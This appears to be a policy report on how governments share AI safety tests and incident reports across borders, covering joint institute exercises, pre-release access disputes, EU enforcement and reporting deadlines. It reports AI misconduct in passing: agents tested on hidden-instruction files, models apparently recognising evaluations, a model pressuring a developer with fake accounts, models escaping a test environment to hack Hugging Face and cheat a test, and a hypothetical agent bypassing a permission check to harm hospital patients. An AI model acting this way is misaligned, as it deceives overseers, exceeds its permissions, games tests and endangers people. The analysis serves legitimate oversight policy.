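Model updates can make a safety evaluation outdated even within one country. Safety engineers traditionally assume that a product stays the same after approval. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu et al., 2026) points out that many companies build on models that someone else maintains and may update without notice. A foreign test from September may therefore describe a version that is no longer sold by November.

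Testing effort affects results because models are inconsistent. If a model completes a hacking task in 20% of its attempts, a tester who tries once will usually see it fail, while one who tries ten times has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89% chance of seeing at least one success. The two testers could report opposite results for the same model without either making a mistake.

Regulators can reuse another country's finding that a model is dangerous much more easily than a finding that it is safe. If British testers get a model to break into a realistic copy of a hospital network, Korean officials can act on that result, provided the same model is on sale in Korea. If the testers fail, Korean officials learn only that one team could not get the model to do this under one set of conditions.

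### The network's joint exercises

Government institutes have tried to agree on these conditions through a network they set up in 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, according to the UK AI Security Institute (2026). They have published three joint exercises.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
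| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaders | US, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Singapore, Britain |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Names withheld |
| Languages | Several, including Swahili and Yoruba | Ten | Nine, for fraud and data leaks |
| Tasks | General knowledge, invented facts, use of several languages | 699 prompts on crime, privacy, copying and attempts to bypass safeguards | 156 fraud and data-leak tasks per language; 119 hacking tasks |

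The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the pilot as a "proof-of-concept". The pilot used a model that anyone could download, so no institute needed the developer's permission. The institutes found that seemingly small differences in method could change the results, as could techniques companies use to make a model run more cheaply.

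The next exercise compared safeguards across languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English, though within about 10% to 15% of the English results. The averages did not show that in Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, the models sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions, which a tester who read only the first sentence would have counted as a refusal.

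By July 2025 the institutes were testing agents, which can use tools. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks such as obtaining a fake passport, or reading a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money elsewhere. One of the two agents behaved safely in about 46% of the tasks on average, and the other in about 23%.

The institutes also tested whether AI models could do the grading. Two AI judges graded each attempt, as did people who spoke the language. In 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, the better AI judge disagreed with the human about whether the agent had passed. Many of these disagreements were about what counts as a pass. When an agent started a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, the human graders recorded a failure, but an AI judge sometimes recorded a pass because the agent had not finished.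 Two governments that used different graders could therefore reach different verdicts on identical transcripts.

For the hacking tasks, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office first ran the same baseline tests on two open models, and then each changed some of the settings. Most changes made little difference. Rewording the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools had no significant effect. Doubling the amount of text that one of the models could process barely helped it, although a stronger model might have made better use of the extra text. Making the output more random reduced one model's success but not the other's. The choice of tasks mattered most, since both models did far worse on one set of 40 professional-level challenges than on the other 79. Institutes that want comparable results should therefore agree on tasks before settings.

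Repeating each task also mattered because the models' results varied between attempts. On the easier set, one model solved 49% of the tasks in some attempts but not in others, and the other model did so with 57%. Five attempts per task removed most of the uncertainty about the average success rate, and ten attempts reduced it only slightly more.

No government could use these exercises to approve a model. The February report names its two models but does not identify which results belong to which, and the July report does not name its models. Seah and colleagues write that they aimed to improve methods, not to measure the models.

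The exercises also left some members dependent on others. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews the published record of who did what. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models, while Kenya and Canada have no documented run in any of the three. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks in July 2025, but Singapore ran them. The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the Kenyans who could spot errors in Kiswahili had no control over the grading system. The record doesn't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role. Either way, a country that has never run such a test would have to take a foreign result largely on trust.

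Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise after the one in July 2025. The United States did not take part in that exercise, though it remains a member of the network and hosted a meeting in San Diego that December. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that the network changed its name around then to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and that Britain became its coordinator. In July 2026 the network published a guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guide is useful, but members can follow it and still get different results, and only another joint exercise would reveal the differences.

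### American and British tests before release

The United States and Britain have tested unreleased models together. In late 2024 their AI safety institutes examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. Each institute ran its own tests, and they published joint reports.

The o1 report shows how much the results of two competent testers can differ. o1 solved 45% of the American institute's 40 hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model. On the British institute's apprentice-level challenges, it solved 36%, compared with 46% for the best earlier model. Two governments that each saw only one institute's figures would have reached opposite conclusions about whether hacking ability had risen or fallen. The results differed because the institutes used different tasks, not because either made an error, and the British set included private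 tasks that no model could have seen in training.

Evaluators can reduce the effect of random variation by repeating tests. Vij and colleagues recommend several runs of each test because most of their own results came from a single run. But repetition does not help when a model recognises that it is being tested. In the July 2025 exercise, an agent asked to create a false identity did so and added advice about using "such simulations" responsibly. The testers counted at least seven cases in English in which an agent seemed to know that its surroundings were artificial.

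The same doubt applies to newer models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, during a British evaluation, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and the British institute agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model in their tests, but disagreed about whether later models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. If the models recognised the test, several countries could repeat it and all get the same falsely reassuring result.

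### How Britain lost early access and regained it

Leading companies have let Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) test their models before release, but no law requires them to.

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards for approved users in fields such as cybersecurity. American organisations vetted it beforehand, but Anthropic did not give it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Business Matters, 2026) reported that this was the first time the company had released a model without going to AISI. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported fears of growing protectionism among American developers.

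On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had asked both companies to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior American official said the request was made because the developers were American companies and the government wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models.

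The official also said this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's testing three weeks earlier of OpenAI's Astra, which OpenAI rated as having a "critical" level of hacking ability. American agencies may have already finished with Astra, or the policy may have been newer than the official suggested.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its position. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) credits private lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and says the change restored access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the reversal as permission for developers to share models early without displeasing the administration. Neither government appears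 to have published the request or the terms on which access resumed, so it is unclear whether American agencies still get access first.

The two countries' requirements did not legally conflict. The White House had made a request, and British law did not require anyone to hand over a model, so Britain had nothing to enforce and the companies could comply with the request without breaking either country's law. Anthropic also had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion, since the export order in June had forced it to switch off two models.

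The American argument for testing first has some merit, because a model that finds software flaws could find them in government systems, and each additional institute that holds the model could leak it. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software, and AISI might find a danger that American testers miss. Testing in sequence also delays release further with each government added. If the United States, Britain and Japan each need three weeks, testing one after another takes nine weeks, while testing at the same time takes three. A developer under commercial pressure will not wait nine weeks, so the countries later in the sequence would test the model after the public already had it.

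Britain could make early testing compulsory. This would give it a legal claim to set against the next American request, but it could also create the true conflict of laws that the voluntary system avoided. A developer subject to both laws might release its models in Britain late, or not at all.

### The EU's stronger powers and smaller team

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a model and test it, so the EU does not depend on voluntary cooperation. The Commission must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission's AI Office may also start with a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its own tests and safeguards. If the Commission then demands access, it must state its legal basis, its reasons, a deadline and the fine for refusing.

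The Office has few people to do this. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit that will use these powers at 36 people. Anthropic and OpenAI alone released at least five models between 1 and 22 September. Outside experts could help, but the Commission would compete for them with the companies it regulates.

Timing is another limit. AISI aims to test models before release, while the Commission's powers mainly concern models already on the European market. By then a developer may have sold access to millions of people.

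Britain's experienced testers therefore lack the legal powers that the EU's small team has. AISI could help by passing its findings to the AI Office, which could use them to justify an investigation under Article 92. Nothing in the article prevents the Commission from considering foreign evidence. However, developers give AISI access voluntarily and probably expect confidentiality. If they knew that each weakness it found might lead to a European fine, some would stop giving it access. AISI could ask for consent in each case, but developers would be most likely to refuse when the findings were most damaging.

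### Shopping for a lenient tester

Suppose five countries agree that a pass from any one of their institutes opens all five markets. Each institute is good but imperfect and wrongly passes an unsafe model 5% of the time. If a developer can go from one to the next until it gets a pass, and the institutes' errors are independent, the chance that an unsafe model gets through is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 22.6%.

With ten institutes it would be about 40%. Each new member makes the agreement more useful to honest developers but also easier for careless ones to exploit.

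The institutes' errors are probably not fully independent, because they share benchmarks, grading models and guidance. Suppose the five use the same flawed test and make the same mistake in half of all cases, and err independently in the other half. The table compares this with fully independent errors and fully shared errors, and with a stricter rule under which all five must pass the model.

| How errors are related | One pass is enough | All five must pass |
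| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 22.6% | About 1 in 3 million |
| Shared in half of cases | 13.8% | 2.5% |
| Always shared | 5% | 5% |

When institutes share errors, a second institute repeats the first one's verdict. Developers therefore gain less by shopping around for a lenient institute, but second opinions also become much less valuable. Five independent passes would be almost conclusive, but five passes from institutes that use the same test half the time leave a 1 in 40 chance of missing an unsafe model. Although common methods make results easier to compare, governments that rely on them should keep some tests of their own.

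The calculation assumes that all five institutes are equally likely to pass an unsafe model. If four pass 1% of unsafe models and the fifth passes 21%, the average is still 5%. But a developer that knows these rates can apply to the fifth, where an unsafe model has a 21% chance of passing on a single application. If a central body assigns the institute at random, the chance is 5%.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports assigning evaluators to AI developers rather than letting developers choose them. Factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues arranged for some auditors to be assigned to factories at random, paid a fixed fee from a common fund and subjected to surprise checks. In results published in 2013, these auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The experiment doesn't show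 how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone. AI institutes are not funded by developers' fees, but one that relies on voluntary access has a similar reason to be lenient, because a developer may withhold its next model after a harsh evaluation.

Governments could instead let developers choose their institute but make them disclose every failed attempt. Suppose that 10% of models are unsafe, and that each institute passes 90% of safe models and 5% of unsafe ones. A model that passes on its first attempt has about a 0.6% chance of being unsafe. If it passes at the fifth institute after failing at four, and the errors are independent, the chance is about 98%. Both models would hold the same certificate, so a government would know to reject the second only if it knew about the failures.

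Disclosure should include what the developer changed between attempts. A company that fails a test, repairs its safeguards and then passes has used the test as intended. Its earlier failures apply to an older version and should count for much less.

### Three ways to rely on foreign tests

| Design | What the second country accepts | Main saving | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full recognition | The foreign verdict | Almost all repeat testing | The most lenient institute opens every market |
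| Shared evidence, separate verdicts | Data and methods, which it judges for itself | Repeat test runs | Secret test material spreads more widely |
| Division of labour | A specialist's findings on one risk | Each country needs fewer experts | Nobody notices the specialist's mistakes |

Full recognition requires all six conditions to match, including the pass mark, which depends on how much risk a society will accept. No two governments have published a common pass mark for a frontier model, and the o1 results show that institutes may not even agree whether a new model is more capable than an old one.

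Countries that share test evidence do not need a common pass mark. Suppose British testers report that a model completed a simulated attack in 8 of 100 attempts. Korea could keep the model off the market if its limit were 5%, while Canada could allow it if its limit were 10%. Both would first need to consider the uncertainty, which a verdict of "pass" would have hidden. With only 100 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%, so either country might ask for more runs before deciding.

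The evidence would have to show how the testers worked and include at least a sample of transcripts. Because transcripts could help an attacker get past a filter, institutes would have to share them only with governments that have good security. Smaller countries would need enough trained staff to read them, which is one reason to let Kenya and Canada run models in the next exercise.

National institutes have already divided testing between them on a small scale. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) looked for ways to hijack OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, while the UK's AISI tried to get past OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. CAISI found two new security flaws that an attacker could combine to take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within a working day. AISI reported more than a dozen weaknesses. Each institute tested in its area of strength, and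 OpenAI did not have to answer the same questions twice.

Mutual recognition risks making countries dependent on each other's evaluators. If the EU had relied on AISI for all its cyber testing, the White House request in September would have left both Britain and the EU without early results. CAISI also said in a February 2026 NIST statement that it will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. That is normal for a government agency, but other countries should consider it before giving up their own testing capacity.

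Governments could combine the designs. They could act at once on a credible foreign finding of danger and treat a foreign pass as evidence. They could also leave the deepest work on each risk to the institute that does it best, with a second institute repeating a sample of the tests. This would save developers less than full recognition would, but a tester's mistake in one country would not automatically spread to the others.

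### Prospects for American and Chinese verification

China is not a member of the network, and neither it nor the United States would accept the other's word about a frontier model. They could still try *verification*, checking whether the other side is keeping a particular promise. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) says the first step is to turn broad goals into claims that someone can check. For example, "Our models are safe" is too vague, but "We ran this test on every model above 10²⁶ operations before release" is precise enough.

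Shih and colleagues distinguish oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. In oversight-based verification, inspectors could, for example, watch a test. A proof-based method could use cryptography to show, without revealing a model's weights, that the developer had tested that particular model. The developer would publish a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights, and testers would later confirm that the model on sale had the same fingerprint. An infrastructure-based method could use records from chips or data centres to show how much computing a company had done. Shih and colleagues say these methods vary in maturity and all need more research and testing.

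A fingerprint cannot reveal a model that the developer never declared. Data centre records might, but they would also expose commercial and military work, and each government would suspect the other of using inspections to spy.

The United States can currently test Chinese models more fully than China can test American ones. Many leading Chinese models are free to download, so American testers do not need permission. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. Chinese institutes could repeat the DeepSeek tests on the same weights and publish any differing results, but they cannot do the same with the best American models, whose weights stay on the developers' servers.

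American and Chinese institutes could start modestly by running an agreed test on the same downloadable model and comparing their results. Neither side would have to reveal a secret model, and both would learn whether they could measure the same thing. American and Soviet scientists did something similar in 1988, when they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their ways of estimating an explosion's size. Two years later, their governments ratified a treaty limiting such tests that they had signed in 1974. The institutes would do better to begin with fraud or data leaks than with biological weapons, because a good test for weapons shows what its designers know about making them.

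## Reporting to several regulators at once

Few governments can test frontier models themselves, so most of what they know about these models comes from the developers. A developer may have to report a serious incident to several authorities within days, under laws that define "incident" differently.

### One attack, several deadlines

Suppose a software supplier uses the San Francisco company's agent to update computers at hospitals in Fresno, Buffalo and Lyon. When a permission check blocks it, the agent gets around the company's controls, breaks into the hospitals' networks and shuts down pumps that give patients their medicines. Several patients are seriously injured. The company's engineers discover this at 9 am on Monday, 1 March 2027, and stop the agent.

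| | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | 15 days: 16 March | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from the state's public-records law |
| New York | 72 hours: 9 am on 4 March | New AI office in the Department of Financial Services | Exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law |
| EU code of practice | 5 days for a serious cyberattack: 6 March | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Article 78 of the AI Act |
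| US federal demand | "Immediately" | Not specified | No rule |

If the danger continues, for instance because some pumps are still off, California and New York both require the company to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. SB 53's reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, is unclear on whether this alert replaces the later report, so a careful company would send both.

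The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets four reporting deadlines, depending on the harm. Developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The two-day deadline is shorter than New York's 72 hours. If the attack had done lasting damage to the hospitals' systems, the company would have had to tell the AI Office by Wednesday.

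A company can meet all the fixed deadlines by filing everywhere by the earliest one, because no law penalizes an early report. It will know less at that point than it would two weeks later, but California and New York accept amended reports. The EU code calls for updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident ends.

The periods also start at different moments. New York's begins once the company has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, while the EU code's begins when the company learns that its model was involved. In July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an unknown AI agent had broken into its systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI said the following week that its models were responsible.

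The federal demand dates from 9 October 2026. Anthropic had just told the government that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, and police in Philadelphia had received a false tip about a murder from an Anthropic model. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published the response of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The task force told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and called this "not optional". Its statement mentions a memorandum of understanding with leading American developers, but it cites no statute, specifies no penalty and does not define an incident. California could therefore hardly designate the federal demand as a substitute for the state's own reports.

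### What counts as an incident

California and New York use the same four definitions of a "critical safety incident":

1. someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury;
4. a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

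The hospital attack fits the third definition. It is also a serious incident under the EU's AI Act, which covers the harms to people, infrastructure, property and the environment listed above, as well as breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. Other events are reportable only in some places.

| Event | California and New York | EU code | US federal demand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
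| An agent attacks hospitals and injures patients | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An agent hacks a company and nobody is hurt | Only if it meets the second or fourth definition | Yes, if the breach is serious | Yes |
| A model deceives its developer but causes no outside harm | Yes, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Probably not | Probably |
| A model submits false visa applications | Probably not | Only if serious harm follows | Yes |

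The American states can miss a serious hack. The EU can miss a warning sign inside a laboratory, though its code partly fills this gap by requiring developers to update their model reports when a near miss materially undermines their case that a model is acceptably safe. The states' gap is more worrying, because a hack that hurts nobody may be the best warning of a harmful one. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

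A company could avoid the problem by sending every authority a report on any event that at least one law covers. Its lawyers might resist, because each report gives a regulator material it could use in an investigation. The European Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* doubts that this will always hold in practice.

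The forms are easier to combine. California and New York ask for the date, a short description, why the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. The EU's first report also covers the victims, the chain of events, the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. Its final report adds an analysis of the causes. A company that wrote the European report first would need to add only a few sentences for the two states.

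### The Hugging Face breach and the AI Office's questions

The Hugging Face breach showed how hard it can be to tell whether a developer has to report at all. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, describes how OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the platform to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident probably fell outside the AI Act's reporting rules, because the Act excludes testing before a model reaches the market. DIGITAL SME responds in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* that one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe.

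DIGITAL SME has the better argument about Sol, since the exclusion covers only models that are not yet on the market. Küsters may be right about an unreleased model. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act describes such testing as something a developer plans, and an escape is unplanned. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the Act.

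The AI Office can request information without waiting for an incident report. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mätzler, whose firm represents foreign developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk were also asked about their duties under Article 55.

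In October the Office sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. The incidents included the Hugging Face breach and attacks on three organisations by an Anthropic model that had reached the internet during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. According to Uuk's November summary, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

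On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. OpenAI and Anthropic could invoke the same research exclusion in response, so an investigation may settle what it covers.

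### When one government wants publication and another wants secrecy

A duty to tell a regulator rarely conflicts with a ban on publication, because the company can report confidentially. Conflicts are more likely when one government wants the information made public and another bans its publication.

Suppose the agent got into the hospitals through an unknown flaw in the pumps' software. The White House task force told Anthropic in October that it expected "immediate and full transparency" towards the victims and the public. It might demand the same here, while French officials might want the flaw kept secret until the manufacturer had repaired it. The company could announce the attack at once and publish the technical details after the repair, as security researchers commonly do. This works if the American officials agree to wait some weeks for the details.

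Redaction solves part of the problem for documents that developers must publish. Under California's SB 53, a company that removes a passage must describe what kind of information is missing and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025). New York has the same rule. Readers can then see that the company has left something out, and an investigator can later ask for the original. But neither state lists a foreign secrecy law as a reason to redact.

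Under the EU code, developers must give the AI Office their full model reports and may black out only what national security laws that apply to them require. Trade secrets don't qualify for this exception, but an American export-control order probably would, because the exception is not limited to European laws. For incident reports, however, the code allows redactions only to comply with other EU law. If the US Commerce Department ordered the company not to reveal abroad how its agent had broken in, the company could black out the explanation in its model report but not in its incident report.

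The Commission could remove this mismatch by using the same exception in both places, but any government could then hide an embarrassing incident by citing national security. Export control offers a narrower solution. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which more than 40 countries coordinate their export controls, restricts technology for hacking software. Since 2017 it has exempted information shared to disclose a software flaw or respond to a cyberattack. Governments could write a similar exemption for reports to AI regulators. It would need to cover only the information the recipient needs to limit the harm. China would have to add such an exemption to its blocking rules before a developer in Hangzhou could use it.

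### Passing a file from one regulator to another

Regulators could spare the company some of this work by sharing its reports, but their own confidentiality rules limit what they can pass on.

Article 78 of the AI Act requires European authorities to protect trade secrets, national security and criminal investigations, among other interests. They may request only strictly necessary data and must store it securely (Springlex, *Article 78 Confidentiality*). The Commission may give confidential information to a foreign regulator if doing so is necessary and complies with international and trade agreements, and if an arrangement with that regulator guarantees adequate confidentiality. No such arrangement with California or New York appears to exist.

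In the other direction, California can forward incident reports only to American bodies. New York's law lets the state's AI office send them, at its discretion, to "other governmental entities", which could include the AI Office in Brussels. But New York's exemption from public disclosure would not bind the European Commission, so New York would need a separate assurance that the reports would stay confidential.

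Both states will also publish yearly summaries of the incidents they have reviewed. California's first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's is due a year later. Foreign officials can read the summaries but will not learn from them how a particular model failed, because the figures will be anonymous and combined.

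A company could sign a waiver letting regulators share its confidential information, which would be quicker than negotiating a treaty. Merging companies often do this so that the European Commission and the American antitrust agencies can discuss their documents and reach compatible decisions. An AI developer has a similar reason to sign a waiver after an incident it has already reported to every regulator, but not when only one regulator knows something damaging, which is when sharing would matter most.

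Financial regulators therefore do not depend on consent. More than 120 of them have signed a 2002 memorandum of the International Organization of Securities Commissions, agreeing to give each other evidence for investigations and keep it confidential. Before joining, a regulator must show that its own law allows it to share. AI regulators could copy this condition, and California would then have to let its officials share reports with foreign authorities. Companies would still try to protect themselves by labelling too much as a trade secret, which Oxford Law Blogs (2025) identifies as a problem for enforcing the AI Act. An agreement could require them to justify each label when they file.

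### A common safety file

Governments could instead agree on one file that a developer submits everywhere, with a short annex for each country. Medicine has used this design for more than 20 years. In 2000, regulators and drug companies from the EU, Japan and the United States agreed on the Common Technical Document. Four of its five parts have the same structure everywhere. They cover manufacturing, laboratory studies, clinical trials and summaries of these. The remaining part holds each region's own forms. Each regulator still decides separately whether to approve a medicine.

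For a frontier model, the common part could identify the exact version and describe its tests, safeguards and known incidents. The European annex would contain the training-data summary and the assessment of harmful manipulation, and the Californian annex would cover the risks of internal use. The company would have to update the file by the shortest applicable deadline. The EU code gives developers five business days to send the AI Office a completed update of a model report, and calls for a new version at least every six months for their most capable models. California allows 30 days to publish a material change to a safety framework.

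If every regulator must be allowed to hold the common part of the report, the company has to put in an annex anything that one government forbids it to send to another. The most sensitive test results might then reach only the US government. If the common part had to list every annex by title, regulators elsewhere would at least know which results were missing.

Incident reports are the easiest place to start. The European Commission published a template for frontier-model incidents on 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). California could accept the same document with its own questions attached. In finance, the Financial Stability Board published a common format for reporting cyber incidents in April 2025. Many of its fields are optional, so an authority can adopt the format without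 requiring every field.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The closest thing to a common file for AI is a voluntary reporting framework. The G7 countries started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened the framework for reporting on that code. Companies answer a questionnaire about how they assess risks, secure their systems, handle incidents and label AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes the answers.

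Twenty organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, answered the OECD's questionnaire in its first round in spring 2025. That is good coverage of the leading American developers for a scheme without penalties. But the OECD does not verify the answers, and no government appears to accept them in place of a report its law requires. The questionnaire also covers a company's general practices, so the answers would not show what had happened in Fresno, Buffalo and Lyon.

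A separate OECD framework for describing incidents, also from 2025, may have more effect on the law. In draft guidance on incidents involving high-risk systems, the European Commission (2025) says it seeks to align with that framework "wherever possible". If other countries did the same, they could compare incidents without exchanging confidential files. The guidance does not cover the separate duty to report incidents involving frontier models.

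### Whether a common form has to be a weak one

When governments must all approve a common form, they tend to drop any question that one of them dislikes. If the United States refused to let foreign regulators ask about cyberattack tests, for example, the form would omit the subject that most worries many of those regulators. Companies could then cite the form as the international standard and resist further questions.

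The usual answer to the concern that a common file will be too weak is to let each country add an annex requiring information that the common part leaves out. Under the Common Technical Document, for example, the FDA still demanded detailed data on individual patients when European regulators accepted less. This works only while countries remain free to add annexes. If a trade agreement made the common file the most a country could require, as the FRONTIER Act would do for American states on some subjects, countries could no longer ask for more than the weakest acceptable version.

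A detailed form can also reveal little if developers decide what its terms mean. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, on the cautious assumption that the model could have done it. Another developer might count refusals as failures and report a much lower figure for an equally capable model. Martino Lena proposes that regulators publish a list of such choices and require developers to explain each one, without telling them which to make. Governments that disagree about acceptable risk could still agree on that list, and each could recalculate the results by its own rule if developers reported the number of refusals separately.
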